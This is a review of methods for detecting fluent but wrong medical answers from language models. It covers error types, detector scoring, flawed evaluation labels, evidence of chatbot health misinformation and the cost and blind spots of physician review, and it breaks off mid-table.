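# Detecting Plausible but Wrong Medical Answers from Language Models Without Human Review or an LLM Judge

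## What counts as a plausible but wrong answer, and how detectors are scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, picking each from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. Physicians and patients now routinely ask such models medical questions; *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 66% for American physicians. The prose is just as fluent when the content is wrong, so a reader who lacks the expertise to answer the question usually can't notice the mistake.

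A plausible but wrong answer is a fluent answer that a reader would accept but that is false, unsupported or dangerously incomplete. A detector is any procedure that scores or flags an answer to indicate that it is likely to be wrong. Most researchers call the problem "hallucination" but disagree on what the word covers. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a review of 21 sources, describes several competing definitions and notes that they make studies hard to compare. It is easier to start from particular errors.

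### One question and four bad answers

An adult in a British emergency department has anaphylaxis, a sudden, life-threatening allergic reaction. Which drug should staff give, at what dose, and what should they do next?

The adult dose in Resuscitation Council UK's *Guidance* is 500 micrograms of adrenaline. The council recommends injecting it into the muscle of the outer thigh, and repeating the injection after five minutes if problems with airway, breathing or circulation persist. The patient should also stay flat or semi-recumbent. *Epinephrine nasal spray for the treatment of anaphylaxis* links standing to cardiovascular collapse and death.

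A confabulation is an arbitrary wrong answer that changes when the same question is repeated. For example, a model might give a dose as 50 micrograms, a tenth of the correct amount, then answer 500 micrograms and 1 milligram when asked twice more. This sense of the term comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's medical example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names G12D. Because the answers disagree, a program can look for confabulations by collecting ten answers and measuring how much they vary, without knowing the correct one.

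Now suppose the model always recommends adrenaline followed by routine hydrocortisone, a steroid. This is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats, in meaning, each time it is sampled. *Evidence update for the treatment of anaphylaxis* (Dodd, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports that the updated 2021 British guideline no longer recommends steroids routinely for emergency treatment, and *Emergency management of anaphylaxis* describes the new guidance as a major change from the 2008 protocol. A model trained on years of older text could well give the old advice consistently. Repeated sampling would then fail to reveal the error, and the token probabilities may be high too. Because the error conflicts with the current guideline, comparing the answer with an up-to-date outside source could expose it.

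In practice, the boundary between confabulations and self-consistent errors depends on how many samples a researcher draws. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, count an error as self-consistent only if fifteen further samples all match the first wrong answer in meaning. An error that changed once in a hundred samples would usually count as self-consistent under that rule.

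A third model answer gives the right drug and dose, then adds "repeat after 15 minutes" and cites the 2021 guideline. The guideline exists, but it gives an interval of five minutes. The source therefore doesn't support the claim, and a program can look for this mismatch if it can obtain the cited page. Heydari and Alavi list related cases in which a model invents a citation or cites a real work that has nothing to do with the claim. An explanation can also be wrong even when its conclusion is right. In *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*, Galitsky (2026) discusses a gout attack after a walk in cold water. The attack may have happened as described, but according to Galitsky, the tidy causal chain from cold to crystals to gout is wrong.

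The last answer reads, in full, "Give 500 micrograms of adrenaline into the outer thigh." This is true, but it leaves out the second dose and the instruction to keep the patient lying down, and either omission could kill. A dangerous omission like this is the hardest of the four errors to detect because, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, it leaves no text to point at. The model may assign a high probability to every word it wrote, and every claim may agree with the guideline. A detector can find the omission only if it has a list of what the answer should contain. In tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors.

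These categories overlap. A model may omit the second dose in every sample, so the error is both an omission and self-consistent, and an unsupported claim may change from one sample to the next. Detection depends on what kind of evidence an error leaves and whether the detector has access to it.

### What a detector can see

At the lowest level of access, a detector has access only to text. It can ask the model the question again, compare the answer with documents, or apply fixed rules to the answer. It can do this with any model on the market.

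With token probabilities, a detector can measure how close the model came to writing something else. Where the dose appears, the model might have given "500" a probability of 0.55 and "50" a probability of 0.40, which is a worrying split. But it might show the same split between "adrenaline" and "epinephrine", which are two names for one drug. Probabilities alone do not distinguish these cases. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by comparing a model's choice between "big" and "small" with a choice between "big" and "huge". The probabilities can be identical, and only the words themselves show that the first conflict is about meaning.

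The deepest access is to internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing each token. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to tell right answers from wrong ones using these numbers. This usually requires running the model on one's own machines, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) explains, and Goldshtein and colleagues note that frontier models do not provide their activations at all. A hospital that buys access to a commercial model therefore gets the text and perhaps some probabilities. Those probabilities may be incomplete, since *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes interfaces that return only about 15 candidates per token. Vendors also change what they provide. GPT-4 exposed no output probabilities when Farquhar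 and colleagues ran their experiments, but it did by the time of publication.

Papers usually call these levels black-box (text), gray-box (probabilities) and white-box (activations), as the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) does. But *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) has only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box, while the paper on entropy production rate has "black-box" in its title and uses token probabilities throughout. To know whether a method would work with a given commercial model, a reader has to check what the method takes as input.

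### Scoring a detector

Sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Some papers treat "correct" as the positive class, so their specificity, or true negative rate, is sensitivity as defined here.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a detector with 40% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
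|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 130 answers, of which 40 (31%) are wrong. It passes 870, of which 60 are wrong. The detector is still useful, since 130 answers picked at random would contain only about 13 wrong ones. But a clinic that looked only at the flagged answers would find 40 errors and might report an error rate of 4%, when the true rate is 10%. The other 60 are hidden errors, which are missing from the clinic's statistics because the detector passed them.

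The share of flagged answers that are actually wrong depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same detector would flag 103, of which 4 would be wrong. If 500 were wrong, it would flag 250, of which 200 would be wrong. A test on questions that a model often gets wrong will therefore make the flags look much more trustworthy than they would be in a clinic where the model is usually right.

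Sensitivity also means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flagged everything would have a sensitivity of 100%. Fox and colleagues report both figures for two methods that use a language model to find omissions in clinical notes. The first caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.7%, and the second caught 36.9% at 6.2%. If one note in ten had an omission, about half of the first method's flags would be correct, compared with 40% of the second's. The better choice depends on how harmful a missed omission is and how many false alarms staff will tolerate before they stop checking the flags.

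Most detectors give each answer a graded score, and someone must choose the threshold above which an answer is flagged. To compare detectors before choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher error score than a random correct one, so it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for a perfect ranking. If the detector in the table produced only a flag, its AUROC would be 0.65, counting ties as half. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which helps when comparing methods across datasets, but it averages over thresholds that no clinic would use. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore catch quite different shares of wrong answers at a false alarm rate of 5%.

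Coverage is the share of questions still answered after a system withholds the flagged answers. In the example, coverage is 87%, and accuracy among the remaining answers rises from 90% to 93%, but the system also withholds 90 correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues measure this trade-off with "rejection accuracy", which is the accuracy on the most confident share of questions, for example the top 80%. They then summarise it over all cut-offs, but caution that this summary is more sensitive than AUROC to the model's initial accuracy.

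Calibration is the match between a system's confidence, stated or computed, and the actual share of its answers that are correct. Among answers given 90% confidence, about 90% should be right. A system can have good calibration without good detection, or the reverse, though people often confuse the two. A system that assigned 90% confidence to each of the 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated, since 900 are right, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because every answer would get the same score. A system that gave every correct answer 99% and every wrong one 98% would have an AUROC of 1, but anyone who took its percentages at face value would trust the wrong answers far too much.

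### What "without human review or an LLM judge" means

An LLM judge is a language model asked to decide whether an answer is right, safe or good. A detector works without human review or an LLM judge if no person or model makes that decision about the individual answer. It flags answers using a computed quantity, such as how much ten answers to the same question differ or how low a probability the model assigned to the dose. Many of the best-known methods fall into one of two grey areas.

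Some methods use a language model for a smaller step than judging the answer. Farquhar and colleagues use one to group sampled answers that mean the same thing, by asking whether one answer entails the other, that is, whether the second must be true if the first is. They tried general-purpose models such as GPT-3.5, as well as DeBERTa, a far smaller model trained for entailment. This task is much easier than judging an answer because it doesn't require knowing, for example, the adult dose of adrenaline. The grouping can still be wrong. In one of their examples, the procedure put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups and flagged a correct answer as an error. Separating "0.5 mg" from "500 micrograms" would be the same mistake in a medical answer. The opposite mistake, grouping 50 micrograms with 500, would hide an error.

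Other methods need human labels once, in advance. Someone collects questions with known answers, marks the model's attempts as right or wrong, and uses these labels to train a classifier or set a threshold. The detector then runs without anyone checking each answer, but it still depends on the people who did the labelling and the cases they saw, and new questions may not resemble those cases. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's final hidden state, and its performance fell when the test questions came from a different dataset than the training questions.

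### How researchers decide which test answers were wrong

Every score above requires knowing which answers were wrong, so testing a detector tends to involve a human or a language model even when running it does not. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, list how fourteen well-known papers labeled answers as right or wrong. Five used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and two of those also used another similarity measure. Five used a language model, two of them alongside a simpler overlap score, and only two used people.

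ROUGE-L, a common variant, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference in the same order. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), whose datasets include biomedical questions, counts an answer as correct if the score reaches 0.5. If the reference is "500 micrograms intramuscular adrenaline", the answer "50 micrograms intramuscular adrenaline" shares three words out of four, scores 0.75 and counts as correct. "Inject 0.5 mg of epinephrine into the outer thigh" shares no words with the reference, scores 0 and counts as wrong.

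Partly for such reasons, researchers increasingly give a language model the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and ask it whether the two answers agree. *DRIFT* (2026) uses GPT-4o in this way and calls string matching unreliable. Papers often call this "LLM-as-a-judge" too, but here the model is given the reference answer, which an LLM judge in a clinic would not have. The method can work very well with short factual answers. Tan and colleagues checked 300 such labels by hand and disagreed with one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a harder test, on 200 answers chosen to include many on which word overlap and the language model conflicted. Human annotators agreed that about 40% of the answers marked wrong by word overlap were wrong, compared with 74% of those marked wrong by the language model. Because the sample was selected to include these conflicts, neither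 figure describes an ordinary batch of answers, but it is clear enough that the language model did better.

When medical advice has no single right answer, the obvious alternative is to have physicians rate it. Wu and colleagues had 29 board-certified physicians rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, with three ratings per action and 12,747 in total. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. That is good agreement, although the measure counts ratings up to two points apart as agreeing.

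The answer key is sometimes wrong. Fox and colleagues, who work for an evaluation company, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the consultations. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. Answer keys can also become outdated. A key written before May 2021 could mark routine hydrocortisone for anaphylaxis as correct, and a detector that rightly flagged that answer would be marked wrong.

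Label errors distort the scores in two ways. Random ones pull every detector towards chance. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a formula for labels that flip with probability $p$:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear as 0.74. But the formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If 10% of answers are wrong and 10% of the labels are flipped, half the answers labeled wrong are actually correct, and the same detector scores about 0.65. Labels therefore have to be more accurate when errors are rarer, which is a problem for testing detectors on models that are usually right.

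Systematic label errors are worse, because they favour some detectors over others. *The Illusion of Progress* scored the same detectors twice, with ROUGE labels and with labels from a language model that had the reference answer. On Mistral's answers to one set of search questions, the score for perplexity, a detector based on average token probability, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower figure; measured from the starting point, the drop is 31%. With a Llama model, however, perplexity scored slightly higher on average under the better labels. Answer length seems to be part of the explanation. ROUGE measures word overlap, which penalises long answers regardless of content, so a detector that responds to length gets credit for finding errors. Answer length alone rivalled several elaborate methods.

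This lets researchers choose labels that favour a particular detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues showed that picking the labelling method that best suited perplexity could raise the share of settings in which it ranked among the top three detectors from 12.5% to 44.4%. They also found that the standard deviation of a detector's measured score can reach 0.04 with a single labelling model, and they recommend averaging over several language models and prompts. If one detector leads another by 0.02 on labels from one model, that is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

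Most reference answers in the common test sets are only one or two words long, a further limitation that better labelling cannot fix. Such short answers leave little room for a dangerous omission, so a high AUROC on these sets is not evidence that the detector would flag an answer that leaves out the second dose of adrenaline.

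## Harm from wrong medical answers that nobody notices

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have no one-word answer. People ask what to eat, which treatment to try, or whether a headache can wait until Monday.

### How often the answers are wrong

In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked five chatbots 50 health questions each: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They published the results in BMJ Open as *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026). The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and two experts from each field rated the answers against criteria set in advance. An answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm if followed without professional guidance. Of the answers, 49.6% were problematic and 19.6% were highly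 problematic.

Half the questions were closed, often with one correct answer, and half were open, typically asking for a list. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the publisher, BMJ Group, gives two of the counts for open questions, and the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic | Total |
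|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 51 | 34 | 40 | 125 |
| Closed questions | 75 | 41 | 9 | 125 |
| All | 126 | 75 | 49 | 250 |

Across the five chatbots, 32% of answers to open questions were highly problematic, compared with 7% for closed questions. A test with only closed questions would have made the chatbots look much safer.

A reader would have seen little in the answers to suggest they were wrong. The chatbots sounded consistently confident and refused only two of the 250 questions. Their references were not much help either. According to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*, they returned about 81% of the references requested, but the median completeness score was 40%. No chatbot produced a fully accurate list, partly because they invented some citations.

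The researchers picked fields where misinformation is already common and wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards it, so these figures don't estimate what an average patient gets. They acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Results were much better for vaccines and cancer than for nutrition. According to the press release, Grok gave highly problematic answers to 29 of 50 questions. That figure looks wrong, because it would be well over half of all the highly problematic answers in the study, yet the paper found no significant overall difference between chatbots. The 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers.

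### Whether newer models do better

All five companies have replaced their models since February 2025. None of the newer tests below reused the BMJ Open questions, so they can't show directly whether the rate has fallen.

The evidence on ordinary patient questions is fairly reassuring. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Four came from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none. The reviewers judged no answer potentially harmful. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* found no harmful advice in 100 answers from five models, including GPT-5.5, though two models left out more key information than the others.

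*Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues rated between 5% and 13% of answers from GPT-4o and three of its contemporaries as unsafe. The drop to zero is encouraging but weak evidence of improvement, since the questions and raters differed. Finding no harmful answers in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and omissions clearly still occur.

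Language models also still invent references. In the rosacea comparison, the share of fabricated references ranged from 18% to 50% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10% to 58% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so readers could at least see that there was nothing to look up.

The worst recent result concerns triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies.

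*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) disputes what the 52% figure means. The test made the chatbot choose one of four letters, barred it from asking clarifying questions and required a numerical confidence score, none of which happens in a normal conversation. The objection is reasonable, so 52% shouldn't be read as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health would misjudge. But freer questions can also produce worse answers, as they did in the BMJ Open results.

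The strongest models probably now give openly harmful advice less often when a patient asks a plain question. For harder questions, and for omissions and references, the evidence doesn't support saying that the problem has shrunk by any particular amount.

### Who notices

A wrong answer does little damage if the reader spots it. In *MEDHALU* (2026), Agarwal, Jin and colleagues tested how often readers do. They took 2,077 health questions with expert-written answers and had GPT-3.5 write plausible wrong answers to about three quarters of them. One sample answer gives cold air as the main cause of pneumonia and dairy products as a contributing factor. The researchers then had 30 people with medical training and 30 without judge 50 answers each, and gave GPT-4 the same task.

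On the largest of the three question sets, the trained group classified 81% of answers correctly, laypeople 67% and GPT-4 57%. The paper doesn't report sensitivity, but we can estimate it roughly from the other figures if we assume the sample had the same mix of right and wrong answers as the full set. By that estimate, the trained group caught a little over three quarters of the wrong answers and GPT-4 caught about 47%. Laypeople caught about 59%, so they accepted about two in five wrong answers even though they were looking for errors.

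Another set contained real questions that members of the public had sent to the US National Library of Medicine. On this set, accuracy fell to 59% for the trained group and 51% for laypeople. Calling every answer wrong would have been about 71% accurate.

The gap between trained and untrained readers is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and these numbers need to be treated with care. The "experts" were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and needed only an undergraduate degree in health or medicine, so they were not necessarily practising physicians. GPT-3.5 wrote the errors on request, and errors that a model makes unprompted may be easier or harder to spot. GPT-4 is also an old model. The paper reports almost perfect agreement between experts and the intended labels (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is complete agreement), which is hard to reconcile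 with experts getting 19% to 41% of the answers wrong.

In one respect, the test was also easier than real use, because the researchers had told readers to look for errors. Patients get no such instruction, and the chatbot's stated confidence doesn't warn them either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, and reported high confidence every time.

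Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), tested models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They recruited 1,298 British adults and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

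When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. For people using the same models, the rates were below 34.5% and below 44.2%, respectively. The control group was better than these users at naming conditions and about as good at choosing what to do.

Part of the loss happened in the conversation. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. A chatbot can then give an answer that is correct for the question but wrong for the patient, and a detector that uses only the question and answer cannot identify the error.

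The rest of the loss arose after the chatbots had mentioned a relevant condition, which they did in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations. Many users left that condition out of their final answer. On average, a chatbot suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, and users listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have kept the share at about 34%, so users' own judgement did little to separate correct suggestions from wrong ones.

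In the most striking pair of conversations, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbot advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each person saw only one answer, so neither could notice the conflict.

Some users steered a conversation away from a mistake. The experiment used models from 2024 and imaginary illnesses, and people might read more carefully or less carefully when the symptoms are their own. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but think it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

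### From a chatbot's answer to a hospital bed

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the treating physicians, describes a 60-year-old man who had studied nutrition at college. After reading about the harmful effects of table salt (sodium chloride), he decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

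Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning with psychiatric, neurological and skin symptoms. Doctors saw it often in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide, but rarely see it now. The man arrived at an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him, and at first reported taking no medicines or supplements. His blood chloride appeared too high because the standard test can register bromide as chloride. The team diagnosed bromism with help from poison control specialists.

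Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He improved over a three-week stay and was still well two weeks after discharge.

The man's blood level, typical symptoms and recovery are strong evidence that bromide made him ill, but the evidence about what he read in ChatGPT's replies is much weaker. The physicians had no access to his conversation log and inferred from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide can replace chloride, and the report adds that this was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When the physicians asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the reply included bromide and a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning or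 question about why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account credible but doesn't establish what he saw.

If ChatGPT gave the man an answer like the one his doctors later got, it may not have contained a false sentence. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, and the danger would have been the missing warning not to eat it. Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, and a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service.

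### Why the errors are costly and the harm is hard to count

The case shows why an unnoticed error can do more harm in medicine than in many other fields. The man had more relevant education than most users and still didn't recognise the problem. Someone who asks for a recipe finds out whether it was good when they eat the meal, but he continued his diet for three months, and by then his symptoms suggested a psychiatric illness. A patient in that position may never connect the symptoms to the diet, in which case neither the doctor nor the company that runs the chatbot learns of the mistake.

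A doctor with a mistaken belief about salt substitutes passes it on to their own patients, but a popular model may give the same bad advice to everyone who asks. The physicians in the bromide case got a similar suggestion when they asked a chatbot themselves, so the answer the man received was probably not unusual. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least monthly. With that many users, even a rare self-consistent error could affect many people.

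There is much less evidence on how many people have actually been harmed. The BMJ Open raters judged what an answer could plausibly lead to. The triage studies used written cases, and the participants in the public-use experiment were not ill. A case report documents an injury, but it doesn't show how many other people got the same answer and ignored it.

An error rate therefore can't be converted into an injury rate. Some people will disregard bad advice or check it with a pharmacist. Others would have found equally bad advice without a chatbot. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the control group and the chatbot users chose the wrong course of action at about the same rate, more than half the time. For that decision, at least, the chatbots left people no worse off than their usual sources.

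However, known cases surely understate the total. An injury is recorded only if the patient becomes ill enough to see a doctor, the doctor finds the cause, and the patient mentions the chatbot. To measure harm properly, researchers would need to follow a large group of users and collect each person's conversation log, what they did afterward, and their medical outcome. In the bromide case, the physicians knew what the patient did and his medical outcome, but they didn't have the conversation log.

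## What expert review costs and what it misses

A physician can catch a wrong answer before a patient reads it, but physicians can't read every answer, and in experiments they miss many of the errors in those they do read. Heydari and Alavi found human oversight among the most frequently proposed safeguards in their 21 sources, although only five of those sources were empirical studies.

### How much physician time evaluations use

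Papers on medical evaluations tend to report how many physicians took part, but seldom how many hours they worked or what they earned. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a large example. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote rubrics, which list the points to look for in an answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* counts 48,000 points, nearly ten per conversation and about 180 per physician. GPT-4.1 grades answers against the rubrics, so testing another model needs no new physician time.

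Its successor, HealthBench Professional, needed more work per question. According to the abstract, as reproduced by the aggregator Wizwand, physicians wrote the conversations, three or more physicians worked on each rubric over three phases, and a physician answered every task for comparison. Each test question therefore required at least five contributions from physicians, and OpenAI selected the questions from a pool of 15,079.

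Rating answers directly is simpler, but each additional answer takes more physician time. In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025), 12 physicians graded 840 texts produced by language models, or 70 texts per physician, and only 90 texts got more than one opinion. Wu and colleagues collected 12,747 ratings for 100 cases, or about 127 per case. At 30 seconds per rating, a single case would take about an hour of physician time.

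The review *For the record*, which covers software that drafts notes from consultations, cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Five minutes is therefore a reasonable guess for reviewing a medical answer, although looking up a dose in a guideline could take longer.

If checking each answer takes a physician five minutes, most health systems can't check them all. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at one rural health system. If a model drafted one reply in each conversation, checking the drafts at that rate would take a physician about 12,000 hours, or roughly seven years of full-time work.

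### How many clean reviews a low error rate requires

A developer who can't check every answer can check a random sample. Suppose reviewers read $n$ answers and find no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small $p$, the logarithm of $1-p$ is close to $-p$. The same rule gives the 3% bound for the 100 bladder cancer answers, in which reviewers found no harmful advice.

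Reviewers would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors to support a claim of "fewer than 1 error in 1,000 answers". At five minutes per answer, this takes 250 hours, or 500 hours if two physicians read every answer. At an assumed $150 an hour, the review would cost $37,500 or $75,000. The claim would cover only one version of one model on one mix of questions, and the developer would have to start again after a substantial update.

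A good system can also fail the test by chance. A single error in 3,000 answers raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 630, which is too high to support a claim of 1 in 1,000. A model with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the target, would get through 3,000 reviews without an error only 22% of the time. Even a model with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail about one time in four.

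Testing a random sample of answers can help a hospital decide whether to use a chatbot, but most of the wrong answers will still reach users. If a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month and gets 100 wrong, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three of the wrong answers, and the other 97 would reach users. To stop a particular wrong answer, someone or something has to check that answer.

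### When physicians disagree about the label

The arithmetic assumes that reviewers can tell right answers from wrong ones, but physicians who read the same answer don't always agree. Aali and colleagues measured agreement among physicians who graded each text on a four-level risk scale. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.848 overall. It was 0.904 for answers to medication questions but only 0.560 for one-line summaries of patients' questions.

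These figures are rough, because only 15 texts per task had several raters. They may also overstate how well raters agree, because the researchers had instructed models to insert errors ranging from harmless to dangerous, and raters agree more easily when many of the errors are gross.

For the simpler decision between safe and unsafe, alpha was 0.754. If the two labels were about equally common, two physicians would disagree on roughly one text in eight. Other studies report worse agreement. In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026), two annotators agreed on 56.8% to 88.6% of conversations, depending on what they were rating.

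Some disagreements between physicians arise because one of them missed an error, such as a wrong dose, and both accept the same label once the other points it out. Other disagreements are differences of medical opinion that discussion will not settle. A majority vote produces a label in either case, but the label can be wrong, for instance when two of three raters learned an outdated protocol.

This matters most when errors are rare. The physicians would disagree on about one text in eight if each independently mislabelled about 6% of the texts. A reviewer with that error rate would mark about 190 of 3,000 correct answers as wrong. The real number would probably be lower, since many answers are plainly fine, but it could still be far larger than the three true errors expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Someone would have to resolve each flagged answer before concluding that the sample has no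 errors.

### Errors that physicians let through

Physicians also approve wrong answers that they would catch if they worked the problem out themselves. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement, and it long predates language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the risk of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

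In 2025, Biro and colleagues published the experiment closest to routine review of chatbot answers. According to PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited before "sending". Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one corrected all four. At least 13 of the 20 missed the error in each faulty draft, so one unusually obscure error doesn't explain the average. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

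Twenty people and four errors are too few to give an exact figure. But if reviewers catch only one error in three, the 3/n rule bounds only the errors they notice, and the bound on all errors is three times higher. Claiming an error rate below 1 in 1,000 would then require 9,000 reviews that find no errors, which would take 750 hours. Two readers who each missed two thirds of errors independently would together still miss 44%, and in practice they would probably overlook many of the same ones.

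Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

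Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the faulty set, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If these scores average all six cases, the loss on the three faulty ones was probably about twice as large. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the faulty set left physicians worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* made that comparison in an experiment with 223 health professionals and reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the no-advice baseline.

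Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's natural mistakes instead of planted ones in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, an assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answer, judged whether its citations supported it, and could change their own answer.

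CORA's help raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. It led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. Problems were concentrated in cases where a wrong answer seemed to be backed by a source.

| | Physician judged that a citation supported CORA | Physician judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to CORA's correct one | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
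| Kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

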